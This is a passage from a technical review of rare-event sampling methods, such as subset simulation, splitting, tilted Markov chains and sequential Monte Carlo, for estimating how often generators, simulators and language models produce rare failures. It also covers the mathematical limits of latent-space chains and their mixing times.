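Whether this happens depends on the score as well as the failure set. Breitung also reports two scores with the same failure set. One gave an estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true value, and the other gave 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. (The second formula seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it ranks points near the origin by the coordinate that leads to the more probable failures, which should produce the right answer.) In the street-scene example, a judge's score might rise early for near-injuries, such as a cyclist lying in the road, but stay at zero for a wall until the hateful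 symbol on it is complete. The early levels would then fill with cyclists, whichever kind of failure was more common.

Another of Breitung's examples has four equally probable failure regions. Of 50 runs, nine found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. A run that has lost a region can still estimate the total probability correctly, because the regions are mirror images and the same fraction of particles passes each threshold in every region. The downward bias Breitung expected therefore doesn't follow here. However, a run that lost one region would have only 75% coverage, and nothing in the estimate would indicate this.

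Breitung concluded that engineers should use subset simulation only where another method can verify the result. Many still use it without such a check, but *Subset sampling method*, a page in the documentation of the statistics library OpenTURNS, warns of counterexamples where the method can fail to converge.

### Equal budgets in simulated driving and landing

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues compared splitting with independent sampling. They sampled simulator inputs, which were gusts of wind for a landing rocket or the numbers that define a racing track. On a given problem, every method had the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000.

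Their own method, neural bridge sampling, replaces the hard thresholds with a tilt that grows stronger in stages. It proposes moves using the gradient of the safety score, and at each stage it trains a network to map the particles to a distribution close to a standard Gaussian, where a chain moves more easily. The table gives the relative mean-square error (the square of the relative error) over ten trials.

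| Problem | Failure probability | Independent sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Car on a hill (MountainCar) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.095 |
| Car racing, first driver | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
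| Car racing, second driver | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Splitting reduced the error by a factor of more than 30 on the rocket but hardly helped on the racing problem. The two drivers in the racing problem were neural networks with almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, and a failure was a race with a reward of at most 150. Neural bridge sampling reduced the relative error from about 104% to 48% for the first driver and from 98% to 35% for the second, which was enough to show that the second driver fails less often. The racing figures don't include bias, because 2 million reference runs were too few to establish the true failure rates precisely.

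MountainCar is a control problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Sinha and colleagues report that splitting did worse there than independent sampling, and they blame the very irregular shape of the failure region, which makes it hard for chains to move around. The measured gap is probably partly luck. By the formula 1/(np), independent sampling with at most 100,000 runs should have a relative mean-square error of at least 0.62, but the table reports 0.24, from only ten trials. A more cautious reading is that splitting gained nothing, even though the score in this problem is a graded reward. On the two-dimensional test function, the adaptive methods overtook independent sampling only below a probability of about 10⁻³, which is also where the saving disappeared in the image generator calculation.

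### Splitting from a Gaussian latent space to a prompt

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* comes closest to testing latent-space Metropolis-Hastings on large deployed models. Its method, RARETRAP, runs subset simulation on a Gaussian vector z that determines the prompt. For each position in the prompt, a fixed linear map turns z into a point in the space of a second language model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens), and the nearest token goes into the prompt. This second model is called the surrogate. The target model answers by always choosing its most probable token, so the same z always gives the same answer.

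The chain changes z one coordinate at a time, adding a small uniform random step and accepting or rejecting it under the Gaussian prior. After going through all the coordinates, it sends the resulting prompt to the model once and keeps the new z only if the answer is still severe enough for the current level. As with pCN, the coordinate steps already account for the prior, so only the score is left to check. According to OpenTURNS, this variant avoids the inefficiency that the ordinary Metropolis-Hastings rule has when there are many coordinates.

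The failures were answers that ran on far too long or repeated themselves. Both have graded scores. Length is measured in tokens, and repetition is scored as 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where Dₙ is the fraction of the answer's n-token sequences that are distinct. A chain can plausibly pass through an answer of 800 tokens on its way to one of 2,000, and every answer has a length, so the score isn't flat around the failures. It still changes in small steps, because z can move a little without changing any token.

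RARETRAP found severe cases of over-long output in all twelve models tested for it (ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), using only the models' answers. It used as few as 200 evaluations, which is too few for precise estimates. Even 200 independent samples would estimate a single factor of 0.1 with a relative error of 21%, and each further level adds to that error.

A different surrogate would also give a different distribution over prompts and different failure rates, and prompts assembled from nearest tokens need not resemble anything a user would type. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* treats the results as reference measures for comparing models, and explicitly not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. It shows that splitting on a latent vector can work through a black-box interface when the score is graded, but a judge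 of harmful content might return scores much closer to 0 or 1.

### Chains over completions

Some estimators for rare text use no chain, including the one in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations because text is discrete. Dorman and colleagues ran their chain on text and made the most direct comparison between a tilted chain and independent sampling. Their chain over TinyStories-8M completions starts with the tilt λ close to zero. After a fixed number of steps, they increase λ and continue from the current text, repeating this several times so that each stage starts from text already fairly typical of the new target. They ran separate series for the high and low ends of each score.

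The first score was the automated readability index, which rates how hard a text is to read from the length of its words and sentences. It suits a model trained on children's stories, because difficult prose is unusual for such a model. The second score was the log-probability of the completion under the model. Both scores are defined for every completion, so they can guide the chain at every step.

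A sample from a tilted target over-represents high scores, and the amount of over-representation depends on λ. Dorman and colleagues corrected for this with a technique from computational chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. It pools the samples from all the tilt strengths λ₁, …, λ_K and gives a sample with score h the weight

w = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ exp(λⱼh) / Zⱼ],

where αⱼ is the share of the samples that came from strength λⱼ and Zⱼ is that target's normalising constant. The constants are unknown, but each is itself an average that the weighted samples can estimate, so a program can solve for all of them together. The weighted samples then give the distribution of scores in the model's ordinary output.

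Both methods had a budget of just over 400 million generated tokens per score. Independent sampling used it for 4.1 million completions of 100 tokens each. The chain produced about 8 million, because each proposal keeps the beginning of the old text and needs only 50 new tokens on average. That total includes 200,000 ordinary completions, which Dorman and colleagues added to anchor the middle of the distribution. They dropped the first tenth of each chain and any samples for which a standard comparison between chains suggested poor convergence.

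In the middle of the distribution, the chain's extra work brings no particular benefit. In the tails, many score intervals contained no independent samples, but the chain produced samples in them and gave estimates orders of magnitude below what independent sampling could detect (one completion in 4.1 million, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁷). The chain's confidence intervals in the tails were also much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from independent sampling.

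No reference value exists for the far tail, since the only other way to measure it is independent sampling. Dorman and colleagues therefore compared estimates from the full run with those from its first half. Most changed little, but some tail estimates changed by about as much as their own value. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. The changes were often about as large as the confidence intervals, which suggests that longer chains would help more than additional ones. A confidence interval computed from several chains doesn't account for the error that remains when none of them has converged to the target distribution.

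In a further run of 2.1 million completions with a tilt towards difficult prose, the chain reached readability scores far beyond those in the training data. Unexpectedly, the texts it found there were mostly repetition. One story introduces a friend whose name breaks down into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times, which the readability index treats as one extremely long word. The model gives such text a fairly high probability, which Dorman and colleagues interpret as a fallback on simple patterns in unfamiliar territory. They suggest limiting repeated tokens as a filter that takes little compute. An independent sample of the same size would almost certainly have missed this behaviour, and a developer would want to know about it, even though the score wasn't meant to measure it.

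Dorman and colleagues expect choosing the score to be a major difficulty in applications to large models, particularly when the property of interest is "sparsely non-zero". They recommend constructing a smoother substitute that correlates with the property. The flat-score bound explains this recommendation, since a property that is zero for nearly every completion can't guide the chain until the chain has already found an example.

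### Chains over prompts

An earlier method from 2024, Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling, runs its chain over the input to estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a small language model choose one particular unlikely token. At each step the chain edits one token of the prompt. Its target distribution favours prompts in proportion to an exponential of the model's score for the unlikely token, and the method then reweights the samples to recover the ordinary probability. The score reflects how close a prompt came to producing the token, even if it didn't produce it. On models with one to four layers, the estimates were better than those from independent sampling with the same number of model calls.

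Each proposal takes a lot of compute because it requires a forward pass through the model and a backward pass for the gradient. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, workshop poster, 2026) adds a preliminary test that takes less compute. A gradient-based approximation screens each edit, and only the edits that pass go on to the full model. Statisticians call this delayed acceptance. It preserves detailed balance if the second test divides out the probability of passing the first, much as the q terms correct for an asymmetric proposal.

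On a one-layer model, the screening reduced running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy, measured on 350 tokens of known probability. Running time also fell on the two-layer and four-layer models. On GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, both the original method and the faster one gave estimates far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low because, for events with a probability near 10⁻⁹ and a limit of 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) calls, the chain rarely visits the region that matters. With a flat score, a chain of that length would have at most a 0.007% chance of finding such an event. A graded score is supposed to raise that chance enormously, but it evidently didn't raise it enough, and reducing the time per step by 16% doesn't make up for needing thousands of times more steps.

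### Steering a diffusion model while it generates

A diffusion model removes noise in many steps, so a tester can also intervene before an output is finished. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) introduces DireSMC, a method that does this. It generates a population of samples in parallel and works on their partly denoised states as well as on the initial noise.

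They define a rare event as a measurement φ(x) that reaches a threshold τ. The obvious reward, 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, is useless for steering because its gradient vanishes almost everywhere. They replace it with

r(x) = log Φ((φ(x) − τ)/δ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and δ sets the width of the transition. This rises smoothly as φ approaches the threshold, so it has a usable slope well outside the event. During generation the method predicts the finished output from its half-denoised state, applies the reward to the prediction, and adds the gradient to the next denoising step. The prediction is poor at the beginning, when the state is nearly all noise, and the strength of the guidance therefore starts at zero and increases later.

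Every sample has a weight that corrects for the steering. If the weights become too uneven, the method copies samples with high weights and drops those with low ones, as splitting does. Metropolis-type moves then spread out the copies. In a two-dimensional test problem, the version with these moves had the lowest variation at every population size and used only 1.6% more calls to the network.

Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever reward the tester chooses, so bad steering only makes it noisier. Their variance formula also shows that the method is exactly as noisy as independent sampling when the reward is 0 or 1 at the end and there is no steering on the way, which corresponds to the flat score. All of the reduction in noise therefore comes from guidance that begins before the event.

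The main experiment used a climate emulator, a diffusion model that generates monthly maps of temperature, humidity and other variables. The events were extremely hot and extremely dry Julys in the Pacific Northwest. Each event had 16 runs of 1,024 samples. About 10 million ordinary samples provided the reference values.

| Reference probability | Estimate ÷ reference | Relative variation between runs | Speed-up over independent sampling |
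|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The speed-up is how many times more computation independent sampling would need to reach the same variation. It accounts for guidance, which makes each sample take seven or eight times as much computation, but not for the pilot runs that Subedi and colleagues used to choose their settings. The variation stays at around 10% as the event becomes 200 times rarer, and the speed-up grows almost entirely because independent sampling needs more computation. The rarest event occurs about 139 times in 10 million samples, so its reference value has a relative error of 8.5%, and the 4% discrepancy is well within that.

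The proof of unbiasedness requires moves that leave each intermediate distribution exactly unchanged. The Metropolis-type moves in the experiments do so only approximately, because they calculate the acceptance ratio from the diffusion model's learned gradients. Part of the resulting error shrinks as the number of denoising steps grows. Another part gets worse near the end of generation, where Subedi and colleagues switch the moves off. They also found that the error from using a limited number of denoising steps grows as the event gets rarer, which is a concern for estimating probabilities well below 10⁻⁵.

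A regional average of temperature or humidity is close to an ideal score because it changes smoothly, so a chain can move from a hot July towards a hotter one. A tester could replace φ with a harm judge if the judge has a gradient and its score distinguishes between degrees of harmlessness. If nearly every harmless image scores 0.00, the smooth function Φ doesn't help, because it smooths the threshold but can't restore a slope that the judge's score lacks.

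## What the latent space can and cannot contain

A latent-space chain can only visit images that the generator can produce, and the generator sets the proportions in which it visits them, however well the harm score guides the chain. Both limits come from how the generator maps a distribution over latent vectors to a distribution over outputs.

### The pushforward

Let A be any set of images, such as all street scenes with a hateful symbol on a wall. The generator produces an image in A with probability

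P_G(A) = p({z : G(z) ∈ A}),

which is the prior probability of all the latent vectors that map into A. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, use the standard name for P_G, the pushforward of the prior through G.

A tester can learn little about how common an image is from the prior density of its latent vector. Suppose a generator takes one latent number, multiplies it by ten if it is positive, and leaves it unchanged if it is negative. The latent values 0.5 and −0.5 have the same prior density, 0.352. But the output density is 0.035 at 5, the output for 0.5, and 0.352 at −0.5, because the generator spreads the probability around 0.5 over ten times the length.

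The harm score depends on z only through the image, so the chain's images follow P_G multiplied by the tilt. Because the score never exceeds 1, the probability of A under the target is at most e^λ × P_G(A). If P_G(A) is zero, the target probability of A is also zero, however strong the tilt. The tilt doesn't change the ratio between equally harmful kinds of image, so in the street-scene example the chain should produce 90 images of injuries for every image of a hateful symbol, even if real streets have more hateful symbols than injuries.

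### Testing a generator and testing with one

When the generator is the product under test, the tester wants exactly these proportions. An image it can't make is not one of its failures, and P_G(F) is the rate at which users would meet the failures it does make. This requires the chain to use the same latent prior as the product. Some operators of BigGAN, an older image generator, draw from a Gaussian with its tails cut off to get cleaner pictures, so a chain on the full Gaussian could report failures that no user would see.

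A generator can also produce test inputs for another system. A tester might use it to produce street scenes and look for ones in which a car's pedestrian detector misses someone. The test then omits any scene outside the generator's range (the set of all images it can output). If the generator never produces people in wheelchairs, the chain will never reach a scene in which the detector misses them.

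In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for such gaps in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are generators trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish their images from real ones. They took 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, used another network to assign each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, and compared the totals. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences. Of three GANs trained on bedrooms, StyleGAN came closest to the real statistics, far closer than the worst, but it still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

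The chain can find images that the generator rarely produces, but not images that it cannot produce. If people appear in one image in a million, the tilt can make them common. Bau and colleagues' second experiment examined what a generator cannot produce. They took photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image that the generator's later layers could produce. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so any image they cannot produce is also impossible for the generator. The search reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of the photographs omitted large human figures and fences, showing the scene as if they had never been there.

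That is strong evidence of a gap, though a failed search can't prove one. A tester is unlikely to notice the problem by looking at the images, because the generator drew convincing churches with nobody in front of them instead of distorted people, which would have been a warning.

### Generators and separate kinds of image

Generators have trouble with data that fall into separate kinds with nothing in between. If one latent vector gives a handwritten 0 and another gives a 6, a continuous generator changes the image gradually along the straight line between them, so it has to pass through images that are neither digit. A Gaussian prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of every point on that line. In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) prove that the outputs of such a generator form one connected set, and they work out how much probability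 must go to the images in between.

Suppose the data consist of two equally common kinds, separated by a distance D, and the generator produces both equally often. Let L be the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, known as its Lipschitz constant. The latent vectors for the two kinds are then at least D/L apart. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the least wasteful way to keep two equally probable sets that far apart is to separate them with a flat slab of width D/L through the origin. At least the probability of that slab is lost to neither kind:

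2Φ(D/(2L)) − 1,

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. (The bound that Tanielian and colleagues publish is a slightly looser version.) The loss is at least 38% for D/L = 1, 4% for D/L = 0.1 and 0.4% for D/L = 0.01. A generator can reduce it by becoming steeper between the two kinds, or avoid it by dropping one of them. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) had already traced both dropped modes and poorer samples to this difficulty.

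In-between images can be identified by their steepness, meaning how fast the generator's output changes around their latent vectors. Tanielian and colleagues ranked a GAN's images by steepness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the steepest were ambiguous shapes such as a cross between a 0 and a 6. Discarding the steepest 20% raised precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, from 91.2% to 93.3%. It also lowered recall, the share of real images that the generator can match, from 93.7% to 91.8%. A tester who filters out strange-looking images will probably lose some realistic ones too.

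For rare failure modes, the in-between images can outnumber the failures. Salmona and colleagues prove that if a set of images has probability a, then the images within distance r of it, including the set itself, have probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/L).

The hateful-symbol mode has a = 10⁻⁸. With r/L = 0.5, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so near-symbol images are at least 15 times as common as symbols. If G is ten times as steep, they are still at least a third as common as symbols. This comparatively large neighbourhood helps the chain approach the rare mode, provided that the harm score rises within it.

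How the tester should interpret an in-between image depends on the test's purpose. If the generator is the product, a half-formed symbol is a real output that a user could receive. If the images are test inputs for a pedestrian detector, a figure that is half person and half lamp post may cause a failure that isn't evidence of how the detector would perform on real streets.

Diffusion models are better at reproducing separate modes. Salmona and colleagues found experimentally that they could do so while the network used at each step stayed fairly smooth. The whole generator composes many such steps, so their small amounts of stretching multiply. It remains a continuous function of all its input noise, so the connectedness result still applies, but with a much larger L. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026), which discusses deterministic diffusion models and flow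 matching, describes the remaining connections as thin bridges of probability between the modes. Flow matching is a related method that trains a network to give the direction in which each point should move from noise to image.

In flow matching, paths towards different modes can cross, and at a crossing the network can only learn the average direction. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) points out that this average may lead into the empty region between modes, even for a perfectly trained network. Following the averaged directions exactly would still produce the right distribution, so the degraded samples come from taking a limited number of steps and from errors in the network. The problem persists in current video models, where *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) treats interpolation between modes as a common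 source of hallucinated content.

### Ordinary-looking latent vectors that fail

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that a deployed generator's failures do not all come from latent vectors far out in the tails, where they would be easy to filter. Its search method, SAGE, started from a random latent vector and used gradients to look for a small change that would make the picture wrong. SAGE is an optimiser, with no acceptance rule or target distribution. Each prompt was "A photo of a" followed by one of 20 objects, and several image classifiers together judged whether the object was there.

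On Stable Diffusion 2.1, human annotators confirmed 80.7% of the failures SAGE found. Only 12.7% of the latent vectors behind the successful cases failed a check for resembling Gaussian draws, compared with 75% for a standard adversarial attack. The check set limits on the mean and variance of the coordinates and statistically tested their overall shape. Even among true Gaussian draws, about 5% would fail the shape test alone. Most of SAGE's vectors therefore looked about as ordinary as this kind of check can show.

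Some of these vectors gave badly distorted pictures. The researchers widened the range of each coordinate around such a vector until the picture recovered or the vector stopped looking Gaussian. They report that each vector lay in a connected region where every sample gave a similar distortion, and that the distortion persisted when they changed the prompt. Other vectors gave natural pictures of a suitable background without the object. For the most fragile objects, pictures from random latent vectors lacked the object 2.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 50.5% in GLIDE, an earlier model.

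A chain can enter a connected region of ordinary-looking vectors and move around inside it, but the tester learns almost nothing from this about the region's probability. In high dimensions, nearly every vector on the Gaussian's shell looks ordinary, including those in regions too improbable for anyone to hit. For example, a box that keeps 90% of the Gaussian's probability in each of 10,000 coordinates has a total probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. There is better evidence for the distorted pictures, because Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues also obtained them by random sampling. This shows that the failures as a group are probable enough to worry about, and a converged chain could measure their combined probability.

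### A flow that stands in for a simulator

Latent-space sampling can also help when the original space is awkward to search. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas et al., 2025) tested this on three simulated machines. A normalizing flow is a generator that can also run backwards, so every output has exactly one latent vector. Kruse and colleagues trained flows on the results of ordinary simulator runs, such as a vehicle's final position and heading, so each flow turned a Gaussian latent vector into a simulated outcome.

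They then searched for failures twice, once among the outcomes and once in the latent space. They had defined the failure regions beforehand, either by hand or from examples in the training data. For the latent search, they mapped the points that defined each region backwards through the flow and drew a new ellipsoid around them. The table shows the results of one of their two search methods, which moves a population of samples towards the failures in stages, using Metropolis-Hastings steps. The coverage score is the share of real failures that have a generated sample nearby, so it measures spread within the known regions, whereas coverage elsewhere in this reference counts failure modes.

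| Simulator | Failure probability | Error, outcome space | Error, latent space | Coverage score, outcome space | Coverage score, latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.0072 | −91% | +50% | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Drifting racecar | 0.0062 | −95% | −5% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| F-16 pulling out of a dive | 0.0043 | −100% | −66% | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The latent space was clearly the better place to search. It is less clear that searching it beats independent sampling, because none of these failures is rare. The latent search used an average of 8,520 samples on the robot, 51,000 on the racecar and 505,000 on the F-16. By the formula 1/√(np), the same numbers of independent draws would have given relative errors of about 13%, 6% and 2%.

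The F-16 error also barely varied over 20 trials. The latent estimates were 66% too low, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so more trials wouldn't have helped. The flow may assign the wrong density to the failures, the sampler may have missed some of them, or the redrawn ellipsoid may enclose different outcomes from the original region. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and only the missed failures would be due to the sampler.

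Rarer failures would make the first cause much worse. The F-16 flow learned from a million runs, which contain about 4,300 failures at a rate of 0.0043 but would contain only about one at a rate of 10⁻⁶. The flow would still assign some probability to the failure region, but that probability would depend on the network's architecture and hardly at all on how the aircraft behaves. Detailed balance would still guarantee accurate sampling from the flow's distribution, but in the failure region that distribution would be a guess.

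### A chain over a language model's activations

An image generator's Gaussian prior is exact. A language model's activations depend on the input text and have no known distribution, so a chain that moves among them needs a fitted prior. Parulekar and Liu's experiment with final-layer activations is the closest published work to latent-space Metropolis-Hastings in a language model, and it shows how much can depend on how the prior is fitted.

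Their method is gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS). They ran 65,536 sample inputs through the model and recorded the final-layer activations, then rescaled and rotated them so that the 512 coordinates were uncorrelated with variance 1. They chose a prior with an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom for each coordinate. This distribution looks like a Gaussian in the middle but has far heavier tails. It exceeds 6 with probability 9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁹ for a standard Gaussian.

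The score is the target token's margin over its strongest competitor, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero. Every activation has a margin, so the score can rank activations even where the event doesn't occur. The rest of the method is multilevel splitting with 2,000 activations. Each level keeps the 40% with the best margins, copies them, and runs each copy for 900 Langevin steps, with the step size fixed after the first 126. The gradient in these steps comes only from the prior, so it is the rising thresholds that move the samples toward the event.

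At 40% per level, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and about 41 million proposed activations. That is about a hundredth of the number of inputs used for the reference probabilities, and each proposal requires running only the last stage of the model.

Parulekar and Liu used the benchmark from the earlier work on chains over prompts, with eight input distributions, three small transformers and 256 target tokens for each setting, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each distribution draws its tokens independently, so even the "English" inputs are not sentences. They compared four methods:

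- the Metropolis-Hastings chain over prompts;
- a second prompt-space method, which picks the tokens at each position separately, guided by gradients;
- quadratic logit decomposition, which has no chain but cuts activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent;
- GA-AMLS.

The table gives the average loss when over- and underestimates count about equally. Lower is better.

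| Model | Chain over prompts | Separate tokens | Recombined activations | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Two layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Four layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

The two prompt-space methods performed poorly largely because some of their estimates were exactly zero. A chain that moves through activation space can approach the event in small steps, and it nearly always reaches it. However, GA-AMLS took three to seven times as much computing time as the prompt-space methods and 300 to 400 times as much as recombination.

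The two activation methods are closer in performance than they appear in the table. The reference probabilities of the rarest tokens are noisy, and when Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that occurred fewer than 20 or 50 times in the reference sample, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat recombination, especially on the two-layer model. It still led on all three models among tokens that occurred 50 to 199 times, a probability of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million.

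### When the fitted prior is wrong

GA-AMLS still underestimated the probabilities of some tokens by a factor of more than a thousand. A likely cause would be chains that were too short, so Parulekar and Liu checked for this in several ways. The chains accepted close to the intended 57% of proposals, even in the runs with severe underestimates. In the runs they examined, the margin became roughly uncorrelated with its earlier values within about 9 to 13 steps, and each level had 900 steps. Five repeated runs for each of 264 targets gave nearly the same estimates, and variation between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total error variance in any setting.

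None of these checks can detect an error in the prior. If the chain works perfectly, it estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution:

P(margin ≥ 0 when the activation comes from the fitted prior).

The tester wants the probability of failure when the activation comes from real inputs. Detailed balance concerns only the probability of failure under the generator's distribution, and longer runs bring the estimate closer to that value, whether or not it is near the one the tester wants.

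To test this explanation, Parulekar and Liu changed only the prior. They used 12 target tokens on the two-layer model for each of three input distributions. The hardest distribution, hex, contains hexadecimal characters. The table shows how many of the 12 hex estimates were at least a thousand times too low.

| Prior for the activations | Severe underestimates on hex |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tails) | 0 of 12 |
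| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

The sample is small, with one run per token, but the trend is too steep to be chance. The choice of prior made little difference on the other two distributions, so a tester couldn't have learned from them that a Gaussian prior would fail on hex.

A second experiment gave the coordinates a shared tail, so that an activation extreme in one direction tends to be extreme in others. This removed the one remaining severe underestimate on hex. Parulekar and Liu take this as a sign that treating the coordinates as independent contributes to the errors. They may well be right, but the change from 8% to 0% comes from a single token.

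Heavier tails aren't a general remedy, since tails that are too heavy would make the prior overestimate rare events instead. Choosing the right tails is difficult because the events lie where the sample of activations is thinnest. A sample of 65,536 inputs will probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million event, so the prior's value there is an extrapolation. Parulekar and Liu chose their prior using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which ordinary sampling can check. This is sensible, but it works only if a prior that suits those tokens also suits tokens ten thousand times rarer.

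### Does any text produce the activation?

Almost certainly, no prompt produces exactly the activation that the chain finds. A model accepts only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each prompt produces one final activation at its last position. The chain adds continuous random noise at every step, so the probability that it lands exactly on any of these activations is zero.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that for standard transformers, different prompts almost surely give different final activations. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final activation. Each activation that comes from text therefore identifies its prompt, but this doesn't mean every activation comes from text.

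Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, address that converse for activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the steered activation. They warn against treating behaviour caused by steering as evidence that a user could cause it with a prompt.

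GA-AMLS doesn't need an exact match, though. The target token wins throughout a region of activation space, and any prompt whose activation lands in that region triggers it. But the region might contain no real activations, or far fewer than the fitted prior implies. Counting shows that this is possible. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ ten-token prompts. Splitting each of the 512 coordinates once, at its midpoint, divides the space into 2⁵¹² cells, or about 10¹⁵⁴, so nearly all of them must be empty. The region where a token wins may cover many cells, so it can still contain activations from real prompts, but the prior also assigns probability to the empty cells.

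Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from steered activations in three widely used models and found none that matched even approximately. Prompts built from the nearest tokens didn't reproduce the steered behaviour, and neither did prompts with many worked examples. Steering is a harsher intervention than the chain's because it shifts the activations at every position and has no prior to keep them near natural values. The activations that GA-AMLS visits are probably closer to real ones, but Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that some may correspond to no valid text, and they recommend checking the estimates against actual inputs.

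Such a check is hard to carry out. Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the activations at every position, and the chain supplies only the last one. They leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies GPT-2, also attributes the difficulty to computation, even with the activations from all positions. The tester could instead search for prompts whose activations fall in the right region, but for the rarest tokens this is the same kind of search that often returned zero.

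## A correct chain can stay in one failure mode

Even when a generator can produce every failure mode and the harm score recognises all of them, a long run may visit only one. Detailed balance makes π a stationary distribution, meaning that once the chain's state follows π, it continues to do so. How quickly a chain started elsewhere approaches π is a separate property, called mixing. The usual measure of the chain's distance from π is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the chain's current distribution and π give to the same event. The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance is at most a small ε, often 1/4, from every starting point.

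### The spectral gap

For chains with detailed balance, a single number largely determines the mixing time. Pick a function f of the latent vector, such as its harm score or one of its coordinates, and run the chain in its stationary distribution. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, define the spectral gap γ as the smallest value, over all functions f, of

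E[(f(z′) − f(z))²] / (2 Var f),

where z and z′ are consecutive states. This ratio is 1 minus the correlation between f(z) and f(z′), so the gap is small if some feature of the state hardly changes from one step to the next. The failure mode that the chain is in can be such a feature. After n steps, the distance from π is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ times a constant that depends on the start. (This needs a chain that doesn't tend to alternate between states, which a tester can ensure by staying put at half of the steps.)

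The three-state chain A–B–C from earlier has a gap of 0.5, and the version that proposes moves a thousand times less often has a gap of 0.0005. For a finite chain, Bhatnagar and Randall (2015), in *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models*, quote limits on both sides of the mixing time τ(ε):

(1/γ − 1) ln(1/(2ε)) ≤ τ(ε) ≤ (1/γ) ln(1/(ε π_min)),

where π_min is the smallest target probability of any state. With ε = 1/4, the fast version mixes within seven steps, and the slow one takes between about 1,400 and 6,200.

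### Bottlenecks

Nobody can compute the spectral gap of a chain in a real latent space, but a simpler quantity, the bottleneck ratio, can show that the gap is small. For a set S of latent vectors, the bottleneck ratio φ(S) is the probability that the chain leaves S at the next step, given that its current state follows the target distribution restricted to S.

The lecture notes *Lower Bounds on Mixing* use this ratio to derive a lower bound on the mixing time. If S has at most half the probability under the target π, and the chain starts from π restricted to S, then the chain's initial distribution is at least 1/2 away from π. The first step changes the distribution by φ(S), and no later step changes it by more. After t steps, the distance from π is therefore at least 1/2 − tφ(S), so it can't fall below 1/4 before step 1/(4φ(S)).

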